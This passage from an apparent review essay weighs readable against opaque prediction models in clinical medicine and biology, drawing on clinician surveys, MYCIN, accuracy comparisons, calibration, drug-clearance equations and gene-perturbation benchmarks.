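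Clinicians have a sound reason for wanting to see inside a model, which is to learn how much weight it gave to something they also know. Suppose a clinician learns that a patient has started using drugs again. The prototype's model, a random forest, already had substance use among its inputs. A clinician who doesn't know how much substance use counted might add it a second time, or might assume the prediction already reflected it fully when it had barely any effect. A published list of inputs would show that the model uses the information, but only a readable calculation, or a reliable account of it, would show how much the information affected the prediction.

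Some clinicians also want advice they can reason along with. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, compared three kinds of explanation for simulated AI recommendations. They preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual example, which describes a case where the advice would have been different. One said that the tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well". The participants also wanted the recommendations to be optional.

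Doctors must also justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes three levels of trust: patients trust physicians to interpret a model's output responsibly, physicians trust the tool, and institutions trust that using it will not compromise professional standards. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues from evidence-based medicine that explanations would be necessary even if they did not influence doctors, because without them nobody can check that a decision rests on a correct reading of the guidelines and the research.

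The argument for readable models is stronger when a doctor is explaining a decision to colleagues than to patients. At a case meeting, another doctor can object to the number of points a score gives for urea, but can only accept or ignore a 14% risk given without explanation. A patient is unlikely to get much from a list of weights and may be more interested in what the doctor proposes to do.

Liability is another reason for this preference. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies, found that family doctors were concerned about who is legally accountable when AI is involved and about systems that lack transparency. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for responding to errors. In the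 United States, groups representing healthcare providers have lobbied the Food and Drug Administration to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices based on generative AI. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate these devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

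The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly favour white-box models. A readable score gives a doctor something to write in the notes, but it could also make a mistake harder to excuse. A doctor who sent a patient home on a low CURB65 score could have seen that the score ignores oxygen levels. The American groups want to shift responsibility to developers, which would protect doctors even if the models stayed opaque.

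Training also explains part of the preference. Many doctors and most biostatisticians learned regression as students, and someone who has read hundreds of regressions will notice a weight with the wrong sign or an implausibly wide confidence interval. But being used to a method is no evidence that a particular model is right, and readers can still miss a problem such as a negative weight on asthma if they don't check the individual weights.

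Habit can also make practitioners more accepting of black boxes. Hospitals have long used software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. One participant in the interviews reported in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said clinicians already regard these programs as black boxes because the programs don't show how they reach their conclusions. Others described their own reading of ECGs similarly, as partly instinct built up over years.

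Being able to work out a score by hand was once a decisive advantage. It still is in a clinic without electronic records or when the computers are down, but it matters less elsewhere. In the American hospitals that automated CURB65, clinicians didn't have to calculate the score themselves, and a GA2M with 56 graphs requires a computer as much as a neural network does.

### MYCIN, which could explain itself

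In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a computer adviser that could explain its reasoning to doctors. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. It used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose antibiotics. The program asked a doctor questions about the patient. The doctor could type "why" to see the rule that had prompted a question, or "how" after a conclusion to see the rules that had led to it.

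In a blinded evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's treatment recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, and Randy Teach then surveyed physicians about what they would require of such systems. In the results, published in 1981, physicians gave top priority to a program's ability to explain its advice. MYCIN could do this, but no hospital ever used it in routine care. It was not connected to patients' records, so a doctor had to type in everything it needed, and a session could take half an hour or more. People also raised legal and ethical objections to computers giving medical advice. The survey measured acceptance, and MYCIN's explanations did not reduce the typing. Still, one system cannot show that explanations are useless for adoption,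 and MYCIN might have failed sooner without them.

### What clinicians say when researchers ask them

Surveys since then have mostly found that clinicians want to understand AI systems, but their answers depend a good deal on the question. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish healthcare professionals each rated 16 short descriptions of a clinical AI system. The descriptions varied in eight ways. Three concerned outcomes (the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis). The other five were explainability, the familiarity of the interface, agreement within the clinical team, human supervision and personalisation.

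In the regression on trust, the coefficient was 0.63 for explainability and only 0.10 for stated accuracy. The five process features accounted for 80% of the total size of all the effects. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement within the team (0.64) had larger coefficients than explainability. If these ratings reflect how clinicians come to trust a system in practice, a hospital could raise their trust as much by giving an opaque model a familiar interface as by adding explanations, and neither change would make the model more accurate.

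The gap between 0.63 and 0.10 needs careful interpretation because the size of such an effect depends on how far apart the alternatives are. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% should matter less to a reader than a drop to 60%. The ratings also measure stated trust in imaginary systems, and nobody had to treat a patient based on their ratings.

Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, seem to have found nearly the reverse, also in Spain. They interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as influences on trust, though participants still consistently asked for explanations to support them. The two results may be compatible. An accuracy figure in a description is only a number someone supplied, whereas clinical validation suggests that others have tested the system on patients.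 Clinicians may also name validation when asked directly but respond to other cues when they rate a system. The ranking is tentative because there were only 41 questionnaires.

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed views among intensive and emergency care clinicians at Emory Healthcare, as reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Their survey in early 2025 received answers from 57 clinicians, including nurses, doctors and pharmacists. Of these, 45 (79%) agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases trust, and 45 agreed that relying on AI too much puts patients at risk. Only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

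Their trust also depended on how sick the patient was. For stable ward patients, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations somewhat or strongly, compared with 44% for critically ill patients. Strong distrust rose from 2% to 12%. Trust was lower when more was at stake, even though the model's readability was the same in both questions.

Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them pairs of mock alerts. Ten preferred alerts they could opt into, and seven preferred recommendations with links to the evidence. A doctor can learn from a linked trial why the treatment might work, but not how the model picked out this patient. The survey may overstate interest in AI, since clinicians chose whether to take part and several researchers were involved in a trial of the kind of alert they were asking about.

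In the Dutch interviews, Mingels and Penders found that AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next. This suggests that clinicians may mean something other than technical transparency by understanding. Their needs varied with their role and the clinical situation. They largely relied on institutions to establish whether a system deserved trust, so a bedside clinician may be content never to see a model's weights if someone competent has checked them.

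*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists in which more than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to understand and retrace how an algorithm reached its conclusion. In the ECG interviews, by contrast, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm worked as long as it was highly accurate. One explained that staff are already overwhelmed: "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". In an emergency there is no time to reason about the computer's output. A few did want explanations, because knowing how an algorithm worked would increase trust or show where it was weak.

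The two groups were thinking about very different software. A doctor who doubts an ECG program can check the trace. The German survey asked about AI that would predict what treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted, and a doctor has nothing comparable to check that prediction against. That may be why the German doctors thought it so important to be able to retrace the algorithm's steps. But they were also judging an ethical decision, and people may expect reasons for such decisions however accurate the algorithm is.

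Answers like these measure acceptance but are a poor guide to reliance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and whether it had changed their prescriptions.

### Accuracy or an explanation

Clinicians can easily say they like explanations when they don't have to give anything up for them. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for it.

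A discrete choice experiment can measure such a preference. Participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, and researchers infer from the choices how much of one feature people would give up for another. *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) describes one with German radiologists. The hypothetical tools differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price. Explainability was not among the features, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy or money radiologists would give up for it.

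van der Veer and colleagues did study the trade-off directly, with members of the public. In February 2019 they organised two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 people who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. The jurors then chose between three systems:

- an expert system with a full explanation, less accurate than a human expert
- a random forest with a partial explanation, as accurate as a human expert
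- a deep learning system with no explanation, more accurate than a human expert

Of the 36 jurors, 31 (86%) chose deep learning for diagnosing strokes, and 33 (92%) chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. None chose the expert system for strokes. One juror said that without an accurate diagnosis there would be no foundation for treatment. Another compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the order in which the balls come up doesn't matter.

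The same jurors voted differently outside medicine. Only 9 chose deep learning for screening job applicants and 8 for criminal justice, where 15 chose the fully explained expert system. So the jurors did care about explanations, but in the medical cases they thought a wrong answer would do more harm than an unexplained one.

The jurors' votes depended on the choices the organisers gave them, with accuracy levels that were meant to present a clear trade-off and did not necessarily match real systems. The results in the pneumonia table suggest that a hospital may not always face such a trade-off. The jurors also voted as potential patients. Doctors could reasonably value an explanation more than the jurors did, because a doctor who follows a system's advice has to notice when it is wrong for a particular patient and may have to answer for it afterwards.

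## How much accuracy a white-box model gives up

The jurors in England voted on the premise that the system with a full explanation was the least accurate of the three. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable, at least when the inputs are meaningful to people, such as age, blood pressure and urea.

A dataset usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin's main argument is that when there are many such models, they will often include one that a person can read. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score with 130 or more factors. On records from Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS did.

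This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The size of the group depends on the data. If the records leave out much of what decides an outcome, many models will predict it about equally well and none will do much better. If the data contain the answer in an intricate form, as a scan contains a tumour, a simple model may miss it. Rudin's claim therefore needs to be tested separately for each kind of data.

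### Tables of clinical variables

Most of the evidence comes from tables with one row per patient and a few dozen columns at most. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning on the same clinical prediction. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs. The machine-learning methods were mostly decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (which look for the boundary that best separates patients with the outcome from those without it).

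The studies contained 282 comparisons of AUC between regression and machine learning. Christodoulou and colleagues checked each one for five faults, such as giving the two models different inputs or tuning a model on the patients used to test it. In the 145 comparisons with none of these faults, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, which had a fault or might have had one, machine learning's AUC was higher by an average of 0.34 on the logit scale, for example 0.81 instead of 0.75.

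The estimated difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, so against a regression with an AUC of 0.75, the average machine-learning model could plausibly have an AUC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. The review also doesn't test deep learning, because it left out models that use images or signals, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer.

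"Machine learning" also does not mean the same as "black box". Christodoulou and colleagues counted single decision trees as machine learning, and these did worse than the other algorithms. In *Interpretable machine learning for prediction of leptomeningeal metastasis in lung adenocarcinoma*, a decision tree predicting whether lung cancer would spread to the membranes around the brain had an AUC of 0.645, against 0.833 for logistic regression. Both are white-box models, but choosing the tree would have given up a great deal of accuracy.

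Later reviews have mostly found small differences too. Gogna, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, found 28 comparisons of machine learning and regression on the same kidney-transplant patients. Machine learning had a median advantage of 0.01. It led by more than 0.02 in 11 comparisons, regression led by more than 0.02 in 7, and the other 10 were within 0.02. In studies with fewer than 1,000 patients, the median favoured regression by 0.03. These figures average the machine-learning methods within each study. Using only the best method from each study would have added 0.03 on average, but reporting the best of several methods tends to overstate its performance.

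Averages across separate studies are harder to interpret, because the regressions and the machine-learning models use data from different patients. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will not regain independence even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Four regressions had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87). Eighteen machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98), and the highest value came from a study of 45 patients.

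Two of the four regressions came from one study of 115 patients. On test patients, ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. A regression with a penalty on large weights had an AUC of 0.90, about the same as the support vector machine (0.89) and higher than the random forest (0.87). The exact figures mean little with so few patients, but the penalty greatly improved the regression without making it harder to read.

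Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, report the opposite order for leaks at the join that surgeons make after removing a stomach cancer. On patients from outside the data used to build the models, machine learning had a pooled AUC of 0.846 and regression 0.775. But only six models were tested this way, and only two of them counted as machine learning. One, with an AUC of 0.871, appears to be a logistic regression with a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero. It used measurements from the first three days after the operation, which most of the other models did not use. The other, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.78, about the same as the regressions' average.

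*Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is another comparison whose labels don't separate unreadable models from readable ones. Across 12 studies of narrowed heart arteries, with 89,143 patients, machine learning had an AUC 0.09 higher than traditional approaches. But two of the 12 machine-learning models were logistic regressions, and the traditional side consisted almost entirely of established scores. These included the Framingham Risk Score, which predicts future heart disease and was not designed to detect arteries that are already narrow. A new model fitted to suitable patients should beat an old score from elsewhere, whether or not the new model is readable. When the paper pooled each method separately, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.78, deep learning 0.79, random forests 0.81 and one common kind of boosted trees 0.82. These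 averages also come from different patients, but they suggest that a readable model gives up much less than 0.09.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

*Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (Juković, Stošić and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 78 patients in Serbia who had had surgery to drain old blood from the surface of the brain. The models predicted who would recover well within six months. Boosted trees had the highest AUC (0.885), logistic regression had 0.881, and a random forest had the lowest (0.870). None of the differences was statistically significant.

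According to the paper, this does not prove that the methods are equally good. With 28 poor outcomes, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.031, but the best and worst methods differed by only 0.015. The study would probably have missed a real gap of that size. The smallest detectable gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so detecting a gap of 0.015 would take about four times as many patients, or more than 300.

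Some reviews find that machine learning scores higher than regression, but not by a statistically significant margin. Nayebirad's *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* pooled models that predict outcomes after doctors open a narrowed heart artery with a balloon or stent. Machine learning had an AUC of 0.91 for early death, against 0.85 for logistic regression. The figures were 0.81 and 0.77 for bleeding, 0.81 and 0.75 for kidney injury, and 0.85 and 0.75 for major cardiac events. None of these differences was significant. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* likewise found no significant difference between machine learning, at 0.70, and regression, at 0.62.

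Gaps of 0.04 to 0.10 would matter if they were real, and they could be real even without statistical significance. They could also come from faulty comparisons like those that produced machine learning's lead in the 2019 review. Depending on the outcome, 69% to 93% of the studies behind Nayebirad's results had a high risk of bias. But restricting a review to studies with a low risk of bias doesn't always close the gap. *Machine Learning Algorithms Versus Classical Regression Models in Pre-Eclampsia Prediction* reports that among such studies of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), AUCs ran from 0.77 to 0.92 for machine learning and from 0.66 to 0.89 for regression.

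Very large studies that run both methods on the same patients give better evidence. In one study of 133,431 kidney recipients, included in the review by Gogna and colleagues, the AUC was 0.721 for regression and 0.720 for machine learning. In another, of 55,044 recipients, the AUCs were 0.728 and 0.735 respectively. Studies this large are unlikely to miss a large gap by chance, so a readable model gives up almost no accuracy on these registry data.

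Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, explain why tables like these suit regression. The tables usually have few inputs, most of which raise or lower the risk fairly steadily, and they contain errors and gaps that a flexible model can mistake for patterns. Hu and colleagues also cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per input as regression.

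The regressions in these comparisons were seldom as good as they could have been. Only 7 of the 71 studies in the 2019 review checked whether any input had a curved relationship with the outcome. Caruana and colleagues used additive models, which can fit such curves, on the pneumonia records, and these outperformed both logistic regression and the random forest. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well on tabular clinical data, provided that the developer looks for a good white-box model instead of settling for the first one.

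### Models pretrained on millions of tables

The newest alternatives to regression are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. The best-known example is TabPFN. A researcher gives the network a table of past patients with known outcomes, adds a row for a new patient, and gets back a predicted risk. The network does not adjust its weights to the hospital's own data, so there is no fitted equation to print.

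*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compares three such models with a penalised logistic regression on simulated patients. Real records show only whether a patient had the outcome, but in a simulation the researcher sets each patient's true risk and can measure how far a prediction is from it. The 48 main scenarios varied the number of patients from 200 to 3,000, the event rate from 3% to 30%, and the shape of the relationship between inputs and outcome.

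TabPFN's error was within a preset margin of the regression's in 44 of the 48 scenarios and smaller in the other 4. The margin was one percentage point of risk in most scenarios, so the errors in those 44 were not necessarily identical. The 4 scenarios where TabPFN did better all had 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. With so few events, regression tends to give risks that are too extreme, and TabPFN did this less.

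In a second test, Ebrahim drew 1,000 scenarios at random. The pretrained models beat regression by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of them, mostly in small samples with many inputs, and never lost by more than the margin. This result favors the black boxes more than the first did. A hospital with 200 patients and 25 inputs might well give up some accuracy by using regression, though collecting data on more patients would be better than switching models.

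More data didn't always help. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, TabICLv2, one of the three networks, predicted an average risk of only about 2.3%. Much of the error seems to come from a setting its developers chose, which makes every prediction more extreme. Under the same conditions, neither regression nor the pretrained networks produced a well-calibrated model in more than half of the samples.

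Differences in ranking accuracy vary from task to task. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that TabPFN performed about as well as the best older machine-learning method on each of twelve clinical tasks. In the lung-cancer study, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.842, just ahead of logistic regression at 0.833, and regression beat the random forest and both kinds of boosted trees. The gap was much wider in *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, where TabPFN had an AUC of 0.822 and logistic regression 0.728, though both models used the same ten inputs. That study was small, and the regression's AUC varied by about 0.09 between rounds of testing.

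*Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, on acute kidney injury, also ranks TabPFN first. One of the models it was compared with was a logistic regression limited to eight routine admission measurements, so a gap between TabPFN and that model could reflect the missing inputs as much as the method.

### Images, signals and long records

A logistic regression on the pixels of a chest X-ray would give each pixel a fixed weight. A tumour can appear almost anywhere in the lung, so no pixel has a fixed meaning, and the weights would be nearly useless. A deep network checks the whole image for the same pattern. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior on medical images and text, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

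White-box models can use images if someone first turns them into named measurements, such as the width of a bleed or a radiologist's grade, but they lose whatever information the measurements miss. Yala, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Mammography-based Model for Improved Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, estimated this loss for predicting breast cancer within five years. The established Tyrer-Cuzick risk model had an AUC of 0.62. A logistic regression on the women's risk factors had 0.67, a deep network that used only the mammogram had 0.68, and a network that combined the mammogram with the risk factors had 0.70. The combined network's AUC was 0.08 higher than Tyrer-Cuzick's but only 0.03 higher than the regression's.

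Deep networks can also do worse than simpler models when they start from the raw image. The lowest AUC in the stroke review, 0.65, came from a deep network that read scans of the brain's blood vessels directly, although it had data on 1,301 patients. The regressions used facts such as age and stroke severity, and all had AUCs of 0.78 or more. They were based on different, much smaller groups of patients, so the comparison is loose, but a scan doesn't contain everything that affects how well a patient recovers.

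In the heart-artery review, machine learning's gain over the traditional approach was 0.13 for clinical data, 0.06 for signals such as heart traces and 0.04 for imaging. The interval for signals ran from −0.04 to 0.15, so there may have been no gain for them. The sizes of these gains also depend partly on the comparator, since one of the 12 traditional comparators was a group of expert readers, who are harder to outperform than a risk score.

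Studies of patients on ventilators show the same problem with baselines. Bakos, Szabó and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients*, reviewed predictions of whether a patient would manage without the breathing tube. Deep learning had a pooled AUC of 0.85, other machine learning 0.88, and the rapid shallow breathing index 0.58. That index is the breathing rate divided by the volume of each breath. Machine learning looks much more accurate than the index, though the interval around 0.58 ran from 0.19 to 0.89. The deep networks did no better than the simpler methods, which included logistic regression.

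Long health records contain thousands of entries per patient, in an order that may matter. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, trained deep networks on the full records of more than 216,000 hospital stays, including doctors' notes. At one of the two hospitals, their model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for a logistic regression fitted to the full record and 0.85 for an early-warning score based on a few vital signs and laboratory tests. For unplanned readmission, the deep model reached 0.77, the logistic regression 0.75 and a simpler baseline 0.70.

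Most of the gain over the score came from using more of the record, and only about 0.02 came from the deep network. But a regression with thousands of inputs is hard for anyone to check, as with the 4,456-term readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built. A hospital that wants a score short enough to fit on a card could lose up to 0.10.

Developers now pretrain models on health records as well. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes one that Epic and its research partners trained on the records of 118 million patients. The model generates possible futures for a patient, event by event, and the predicted risk is the share of those futures in which the outcome occurs. On 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models that the team had trained for each task. Using a single model for all 78 tasks could also save a hospital a lot of work, an advantage that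 AUC comparisons don't measure.

For images, Rudin proposes building readable parts into the network. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples, so a user can see which beak or wing it matched. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. But it still computes the similarity through layers of weights that nobody can follow. No model that takes raw images as input is yet a white box by the standard CURB65 meets.

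### What a gap of 0.02 is worth

A model with an AUC of 0.82 ranks two more pairs of patients correctly in every hundred than a model with an AUC of 0.80. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients die. That makes 90,000 pairs of one patient who dies and one who survives, and the better model ranks 1,800 more of them correctly.

The difference between the two models can also be counted in patients rather than pairs. Suppose the hospital sets the models' thresholds so that each flags 180 of the 900 survivors. If the scores of survivors and of patients who die follow bell curves of equal width, the weaker model would flag about 64 of the 100 patients who die and the better one about 67. Flagging three more of these patients in every thousand patients overall is worthwhile if the gain is real and doctors act on the flags.

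A gap of that size can easily disappear when a model is used at another hospital. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports an AUC of 0.964 on held-back patients, 0.925 on patients from a later period and 0.858 at a different hospital. In the transplant review, 12 reports gave a model's AUC for delayed kidney function both on its own data and on outside patients, and the median drop was 0.02, as large as the gap itself. A small lead on a developer's own patients is therefore weak evidence of which model will be ahead elsewhere.

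*Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that predict low blood pressure just after the anaesthetic is given. Regression had a pooled AUC of 0.79, random forests 0.82 and other machine learning 0.83. The random forest figure includes a perfect 1.000 from a study of 318 patients, which is more likely to reflect a fault in the study than a flawless model. Of the best models from each of the 17 studies, only one was tested at another institution. It was a logistic regression, and its AUC fell from 0.701 to 0.654, so readable models can lose accuracy in new places too.

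Calibration can matter more than a small advantage in AUC. The two British heart-risk models differed by only 0.005 in AUC, yet one would have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment. But 56 of the 71 studies in the 2019 review didn't mention calibration, and only two of the 13 stroke studies reported it.

Regression is not automatically better calibrated than boosted trees. In the Serbian study, the logistic regression with five inputs had a calibration slope of 0.69, where 1 is ideal, so its predicted risks were too extreme. Dropping two inputs improved the slope to 0.83, but the boosted trees were closest to 1, at 0.94. With 78 patients, all three slopes are uncertain.

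Differences between hospitals can increase prediction error far more than the choice of method. Ebrahim also tested the models on data from a large stroke trial, where the rate of death or dependency was 80% in one population and 55% in another. Both the regression and the pretrained networks predicted risks that were off by 20 to 22 percentage points on average. Correcting the predictions with two numbers estimated from 500 local patients reduced the error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. Using only 100 patients helped less, and in the simulations it usually made calibration worse.

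Two models can also have nearly the same AUC and disagree about a particular patient. Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* describes a study in *The BMJ* that compared 19 ways of predicting heart disease and stroke, 12 of them machine learning. For patients with a risk of about 10% on a conventional calculator, a random forest predicted risks from 2.9% to 9.2%. This was partly because some methods, including ordinary logistic regression, treated patients as healthy when their records had stopped early.

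This complicates Rudin's argument. A large group of models with nearly equal accuracy may well include a readable one, but their accuracy is similar only on average, and they can give the same man different risks. If a doctor prescribes statins at a risk of 10% or more, the choice between two such models can decide whether he gets them.

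## White-box and black-box models in biological research

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe statins needs a predicted risk. Biologists who study heart disease may have no use for the prediction itself, but they build models hoping that an accurate one will reflect something true about the disease's cause.

A clinician who uses an accurate but unreadable model therefore loses a way to check its score, while for a biologist studying disease, such a model may defeat the purpose of the project. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* calls such a model "a statistical curiosity" at best. Not every biologist would go that far. De Lorenzo (2024) notes in *The principle of uncertainty in biology* that molecular biologists long assumed they had to understand a mechanism before they could use it, and that machine learning now lets them skip that step. Someone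 who only needs an enzyme that survives in hot water may be glad to skip it.

Readable weights don't supply a mechanism either. *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (Lee, Gitter and colleagues, 2021) cites the asthma rule from the pneumonia records. Anyone could read that rule, but it showed nothing about what asthma does to infected lungs.

### A drug equation

In a mechanistic model, biologists write down in equations how they think a system works, then use data to estimate the quantities in those equations. The one-compartment model of a drug injected into a vein treats the body as a single well-mixed tank. The drug spreads through the tank at once and leaves at a rate proportional to the concentration *C* that remains:

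$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC, \qquad C(0) = \frac{\text{dose}}{V}$$

The solution is a curve that falls by the same fraction every hour:

$$C(t) = \frac{\text{dose}}{V}\,e^{-kt}, \qquad k = \frac{CL}{V}$$

*V*, the volume of distribution, is the size the tank would need to be to produce the concentration found just after the injection. *CL*, the clearance, is the volume of blood plasma that the body clears of the drug each hour.

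Suppose a patient gets 500 mg of a drug with a volume of 50 litres and a clearance of 5 litres an hour (invented figures). The concentration starts at 10 mg per litre, and the elimination rate constant, *k*, is 5/50, or 0.1 per hour. The half-life is 0.693/*k*, or about 7 hours, and after 24 hours 0.9 mg per litre remains. If kidney disease halves the clearance, the half-life doubles to 14 hours and 3.0 mg per litre remains after a day. A doctor who knows the clearance can work this out without records of any similar patient. A logistic regression would need similar patients in its training data, and its weight for kidney disease would partly reflect how doctors had treated them.

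The parameters have their intended meaning only if the model's assumptions hold. Some drugs move so readily from the blood into fat that their volume of distribution, *V*, is hundreds of litres and does not match the size of any real space in the body. Estimates can also depend on values taken from other studies. *Pharmacokinetic Properties of the Nephrotoxin Orellanine in Rats* calculates the clearance of a mushroom poison by multiplying the measured *k* by a published value for the volume of fluid outside cells. If the poison really spread through twice that volume, the true clearance would be twice the estimate, though the concentration would fall at the same rate.

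Mechanistic models are also slow to build and hard to fit to the amount of data modern experiments produce, according to *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy*, a review of ways to combine them with deep learning. *A physics-informed neural network approach for estimating population-level pharmacokinetic parameters* describes one combination, in which a neural network does the fitting, constrained by the drug equation. The network is opaque, but it estimates a volume and an elimination rate that a pharmacologist can interpret.

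### Deep networks against simple sums

Nobody can write down equations for a whole human cell. Biologists find out what a gene does by switching it on or off and measuring how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs, too many to test. Several groups have therefore trained deep networks to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

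Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such networks. Five were foundation models pretrained on data from large numbers of single cells. The first test used data from experiments that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The networks trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers ran this test with five random splits of the pairs.

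They compared the networks with two very simple baselines. One always predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added up the effects of the two single genes:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the activity of a third gene, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 after raising gene A and 2.5 after raising gene B. The additive baseline adds the two increases, 1.0 and 0.5, to 2.0 and predicts 3.5 for the pair. If the measured value is 3.4, the error is 0.1. The study squared these errors for the 1,000 most active genes, added them and took the square root. By this measure, every network had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs. Other metrics gave the same overall result.

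The additive model is as readable as CURB65, but it assumes that genes don't interact, and interactions are what a biologist would most like to discover. Two genes interact when their combined effect is much larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they work on the same process. The data contained 5,035 of these interactions. The networks could in principle find them, but they did no better than the "no change" baseline, which predicts a departure from the sum wherever the single effects are large. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

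In a second test, the networks had to predict the effect of turning down a single gene that was not perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of all the training perturbations. The linear model summarised each gene in ten numbers and fitted a 10-by-10 grid of weights. A reader can follow that arithmetic, but each of the ten numbers blends many genes, so no weight has a biological name. The result is therefore weak support for interpretability, though it does show that the networks' opacity brought no consistent gain in accuracy.

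The best predictions came from a linear model that used a description of the perturbed genes taken from experiments on another cell line. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only a little. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code, but the study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines.

Other groups have found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning methods, and in *Systema* simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets. In *PerturBench* (2024), however, several deep models beat the linear model on every metric, on the same gene pairs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues later used. The linear model still did well enough to suggest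 that for most pairs, the two genes' effects add up.

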